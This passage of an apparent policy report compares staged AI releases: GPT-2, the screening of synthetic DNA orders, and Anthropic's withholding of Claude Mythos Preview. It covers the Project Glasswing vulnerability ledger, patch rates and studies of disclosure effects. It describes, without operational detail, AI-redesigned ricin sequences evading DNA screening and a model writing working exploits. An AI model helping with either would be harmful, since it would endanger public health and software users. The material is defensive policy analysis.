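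The best evidence on m covers only part of the process. In a sample of 1,417 reports that vendors received through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, the median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. If the rate is constant, m would be between about 2.1 and 2.6. Lbath and colleagues also give 90-day figures for two older automated testing services. Software projects fixed 71 percent of the bugs from OSS-Fuzz, which is part of their normal workflow, for a rate of about 5.0. Linux developers fixed 26 percent of those from syzbot, which sends its reports in bulk, for a rate of about 1.2. In Commey's formula, with a at 0.95 and a nine-month window, the chance of success would be 83 percent at the OSS-Fuzz rate and 45 percent at the syzbot rate.

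All of these figures overestimate m because they track flaws only until a fix exists, not until users install it. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared companies with and without early access to Mythos Preview, and had data on when vendors released fixes but not on when users installed them. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon estimate that organizations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025.

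It is also uncertain how much attackers have sped up. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploits and was also part of the evidence for the simulated panel. In that data, the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has roughly tripled since 2018. Lbath and colleagues looked at the US government's list of exploited flaws and found that this share has stayed between 24 and 30 percent since 2022, with no trend. The two sources cover different years and different flaws, so both may be right. But if attackers had not sped up by 2026, they were perhaps not yet using the new models much, and keeping those models from them would help less for now.

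Three dates for each release would do much to decide between the models: when selected defenders got access, when most of the affected systems had the resulting patches, and when attackers first used a comparable model. If the patches usually come before attackers use such a model, a head start like the one Landolt and colleagues propose is worthwhile. Otherwise, Commey's objection holds, and a laboratory would do more good by helping defenders deploy patches faster than by making everyone else wait longer. Choosing between continued restriction and open release would also require an estimate of how many people would misuse a model only because it was free to download, which Commey lists among the quantities nobody has measured.

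## Later releases that had someone to warn: protein-design screening and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI had nobody it could ask to fix the problems GPT-2 might cause. Two later groups held something back while companies worked on fixes. In the first case, researchers found that AI could help people evade the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders. In the second, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

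### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company. Many of these companies run screening software that compares each order with known toxins and other dangerous proteins. Researchers can now use AI to redesign a protein, and the new version may differ so much from the original that the software misses it.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested DNA companies' screening with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, they used AI to write alternative codes for the toxin ricin and tried them on four companies. Almost all of the codes passed. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

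The researchers knew whom to warn, because only DNA companies and the makers of their screening software could fix the problem. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) describe testing the screening with four DNA companies and developing patches for it. The patches were in use before the paper came out in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop.

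In a second test, the patched software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. All the sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear how well the resulting proteins would have worked.

The best detector of GPT-2 text was about as accurate, at 95 percent, but OpenAI considered that too low for a detector to be used alone. A DNA company is in a better position than a social network because it handles far fewer orders than a network handles posts, and it can contact the customer when the software flags an order.

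The patch improved the screening software but didn't change the AI design tools. Those tools were open source and already available to download, so the researchers could delay only the news that the tools defeated the screening. The patch also helps only at companies that install it. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, pointed to a harder problem. Screening software looks for known dangerous proteins, but companies may eventually need to recognize ones that nobody has seen before.

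The sensitive data and code stayed restricted after publication. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds them in tiers, and applicants have to explain who they are and what they want to do. Publishing everything would have been riskier than publishing the details of a patched software flaw, because a few dangerous sequences still passed screening and some companies might not have updated their software.

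### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and who got it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had not trained the model specifically for hacking. According to Mosk, its hacking ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

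Anthropic published much more evidence than OpenAI had in February 2019. In one test, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. An automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

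Outsiders could check some of these findings. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a computer running the operating system OpenBSD. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records. The maintainers had released the fix on 25 March, 13 days before the announcement, and the surrounding code was 27 years old. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified here.

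The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, which was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would have been harder.

Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries followed in June. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

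The partners could use the model on their own products and on open-source software. At first they had to keep their findings within the program, which was a drawback because a flaw that one company finds in shared code can affect many others. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began to let them share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure.

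### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Companies such as Microsoft can repair their own products without telling anyone outside. Open-source software needs more coordination, and Anthropic has done much of the searching there itself. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. A suspected flaw goes through these steps:

1. A Claude model reports a crash or a possible vulnerability. Anthropic calls this a candidate.
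2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report.
3. The project's maintainers receive the report, and Anthropic's usual 90-day disclosure procedure begins. Some maintainers ask for all of Anthropic's findings, including unchecked ones.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Until it can publish the details, it posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description of the flaw. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not changed the text since posting it.

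The ledger and its summary page show how many findings get through each step. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a security mailing list notice about Anthropic's new dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
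| Reported findings without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched about 6 percent of the reported findings by May and 12 percent by November. But the number of unpatched findings roughly tripled, because Anthropic reported them faster than maintainers patched them.

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without an announcement, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

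### A public version after nine weeks

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its main safeguard, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is to have the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer when a user asks about certain topics. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and admitted that some harmless questions would be affected.

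According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the filters look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and building advanced AI. Selected defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

In June, Anthropic called its new safeguards robust enough for a general release. Less than three weeks earlier, it had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this. It did not wait for maintainers to patch the flaws it had reported to them. By 22 May, they had fixed only 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity ones.

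Anthropic ended its delay when it decided that its filters were good enough, much as OpenAI had decided for itself when to release each version of GPT-2. The public wait was far shorter than the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues had calculated. But the two delays aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic kept the least restricted version for selected users and never published either model's weights.

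The filters did not stop all outsiders from finding flaws. Someone using a Claude Fable model found the vulnerability that Madhavapeddy patched in August, though that person may have had special permission. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with a separate program for security professionals and created three levels of access.

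### Firms with access compared with firms without it

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used public records to study whether early access helped defenders. He compared 13 Project Glasswing members (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of these firms could join the project.

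Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed and so allows for one group being larger from the start. If, for example, the members' disclosures tripled while the Chinese firms' grew by half, the method would attribute a doubling to access, because 3 divided by 1.5 is 2.

In the real data, the members' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month from a starting point of 29. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the extra findings were not mostly trivial. They also do not seem to have been an old backlog, because the median time between reserving a catalog number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

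Mosk also added nine Russian firms, which Anthropic excludes too, but this hardly tested the result because they had only ten vulnerabilities between them during the year. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China is more informative, since they resemble the members more closely. Relative to these firms, the increase was only about 40 percent and the statistical evidence was weaker. This may be partly because the comparison had to stop in May, before some of the 26 might have gained access.

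It is also hard to tell how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. The most direct evidence that the model helped is that the firms' own teams found about 4 published vulnerabilities per firm each month before they had access and 32 afterwards. But these finds make up only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers could not use the model, though some of the newcomers may have worked for other partners. Others probably had help from better public models.

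### Whether more disclosures led to more attacks

Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4 percent of the members' vulnerabilities within a month of publication, and afterward that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

The share fell mostly because the members disclosed more vulnerabilities. If a company discloses 500 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 7 of them, the share is 1.4 percent. If it then discloses 1,000 and attackers still exploit 7, the share is 0.7 percent. Of the vulnerabilities the members disclosed each month, Mosk found that attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch.

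Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive. It was not statistically significant over three months in the comparison with Chinese firms, or over one month in the comparison with the 26 others. The counts are also small. In the Chinese comparison, attackers exploited 59 of the members' flaws and 8 of the Chinese firms' within three months.

The result is still encouraging, because publishing many more flaws apparently did not give attackers many more useful ones. But it does not show that Project Glasswing prevented attacks, because the number of zero-days attackers used has not fallen so far. Mosk thinks any drop would come later, since attackers had largely developed the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch. His data rule out a doubling of attacks but could easily miss a smaller change in either direction.

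Mosk also looked for delays in repairs. The members fixed flaws reported to them through the Zero Day Initiative about as fast as before. Companies and volunteers that package Linux software also kept up, with a median repair time of one day after publication. But he could observe only flaws that somebody had fixed and published, and he had no data on when users installed the patches.

Published counts may leave out many flaws. In the first month, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, while the 13 firms in Mosk's study published only about 470 extra vulnerabilities a month. Some of the difference probably comes from online services, which a company can repair without publishing a record, but the rest could be a long queue of flaws waiting to be published.

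### VulnCheck's count and Anthropic's ledger

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, was much more critical. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes among Anthropic's 37,966 findings. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. He also counted 442 entries in the public CVE catalog that credited Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total.

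The ratio of 217 to 37,966 is misleading because the larger number counts every candidate Claude produced before anyone checked it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. It is better to compare 217 with the 5,087 reported findings, since maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

Garrity's count of 217 fixes is also probably too low, since Anthropic counts 629 patches on the same date. The ledger gives a finding's details only after the waiting period, which can continue for weeks after a patch, so many of the newer patches are probably missing from the 217. If so, the 15 new fixes mostly reflect how slowly Anthropic publishes details. Even by Anthropic's count, most of the reported findings had no known patch.

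Garrity took the jump in the ledger's duplicates, from 2 to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic defines these duplicates as cases where Claude reported the same flaw twice. That is less worrying for security but still a burden on maintainers, who had already received many of the duplicates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic said in October it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports. Its November figure was lower, at 3,225, probably because it had removed duplicates.

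Attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities, and Garrity asked whether the rest were of any use to them. The project aims to find flaws before attackers do, so the number may also be low because maintainers fixed dangerous flaws in time. The count alone doesn't show whether the other 440 were harmless.

### What happened to 45 reports about curl

The 94 percent confirmation rate from Anthropic's outside firms is a poor guide to how useful the reports are, because it includes known flaws and flaws that maintainers may never fix. The case of curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, is a better guide.

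In October, one of curl's maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. Anthropic had started the service because it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and maintainers have to check the findings themselves. On 5 November, curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email.

When Garrity wrote his article, the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34 as vulnerabilities. The final result, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published nine days later, was worse in one way and better in another:

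| The maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11 percent of the 45 reports described vulnerabilities, but 41 described a real problem. The share of vulnerabilities was lower partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often classified problems as vulnerabilities. The one report that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

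Stenberg complained about the length of the reports and noted that users had never run into most of the bugs. He may withdraw curl from the service if the findings remain this minor.

### Whether volunteers' lack of time explains the difference

Mosk found that companies with access kept up with their repairs, while most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects remained unpatched. One explanation, which Anthropic gave in May, is that companies pay people to fix their own code, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. In three weeks, companies had used Anthropic's Claude Security tool, running a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. But Anthropic did not say how many flaws the tool had found, so the share that companies fixed is unknown.

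Firefox supports the explanation, even though its code is open source. Its developer, Mozilla, has paid staff and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. Having someone with the time and responsibility to fix the code seems to matter more than whether the code is public. Mosk's estimate also rises when he leaves out the Linux Foundation, so the foundation's disclosures evidently grew less than the companies' did. But that is only one organization, and it may catalog flaws in an unusual way.

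Curl is a partial exception. Thirteen days after the email arrived, its maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the real problems. But they are experienced, they had asked for the scan, and they worked very hard that week. A project with one part-time maintainer could not do the same.

Some of the delay happens before a maintainer sees anything. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers as checked reports. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many more were real and that it lacked the capacity to report them.

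Companies may have a similar problem. VulnCheck reported in an earlier article on the ledger that companies' security teams were also struggling with the number of reports. That problem would not show up in Mosk's data until the companies published the flaws.

The two accounts also differ because Mosk started with published flaws, most of which already had a fix, while Garrity started with every suspicion that Claude had raised. *Glasswing* (2026), from KIberblick, a German website about AI, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Volunteers' lack of time explains some of the slow patching in open-source projects, but the different starting points probably explain more of the disagreement. To settle it, researchers would need to know how many flaws each partner had found and how many it had fixed.

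### Comparison with the GPT-2 release

| | GPT-2 | Protein-design screening | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could fix the problem | No single party | DNA companies and makers of screening software | Makers of the affected software |
| The fix | Imperfect detectors and warier readers | A patch that caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences | A separate patch for each flaw |
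| Length of the delay | 264 days for the largest version | About two years for the paper | 63 days for a public version with filters |
| What ended the delay | OpenAI's judgment | Publication, once the patches were in use | Anthropic's judgment of its filters |
| Early evidence | Writing samples and test scores | Tests before and after the patch | Test scores, some patched flaws and, from May, a ledger |
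| Who was left out | Most outside researchers | People without approval to see the sensitive data | Chinese and Russian firms, independent researchers and many small projects |

Project Glasswing withheld both the details of individual flaws and the model that found them. The flaws went through ordinary coordinated disclosure, but there was no patch for the model, just as there was none for GPT-2. Fixing one flaw does not stop a similar model from finding another.

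The repairs were still worth more than the defenses against GPT-2, because each patch permanently removes a flaw that an attacker with a similar model could have used. Programmers keep adding new flaws, but they can use such a model to check code before releasing it.

Anthropic's evidence was also better. Anyone could look up the OpenBSD patch. The most impressive claim, that partners found 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, is the hardest to check because the partners have not published most of them.

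Competitors limited the usefulness of both delays. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that a staged release was not particularly useful for GPT-2 because others could easily copy the model, but that it might set a precedent. Mythos Preview was much harder to build, yet Z.ai announced a model with similar hacking abilities about four months later.

### Firms and researchers without access

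The researchers OpenAI turned down in 2019 mostly lost a chance to study GPT-2, but companies without access to Mythos Preview could be less secure. Chinese firms such as Huawei and Lenovo, and Russian ones such as Yandex and Kaspersky, had to use other models. In a US government test of exploit writing, GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models of the time, scored 21.4, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

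This can also affect people in other countries, where customers use some of the Chinese products that attackers exploit. Many of these products are routers and cameras, which attackers infect and combine into large networks that can attack anyone.

Anthropic's restrictions on China and Russia predate Mythos Preview. One security argument for keeping them is that Chinese law requires companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days, and the government could exploit those that are still unpatched. But most of the flaws in question are in the companies' own products, and the law already requires them to report any they find with other models.

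Many independent researchers earn money from bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. Those without access now had to compete with company teams that had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and found that those who had worked only on the members' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had not worked on it.

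The researchers kept working, and their reports on other non-Chinese companies' software rose to about two and a half times the earlier level. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached firms without access. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the increase in disclosures, because part of the decline had already begun in 2025. Mosk had no data on the researchers' incomes, so it is unclear whether the new work paid as well as the old.
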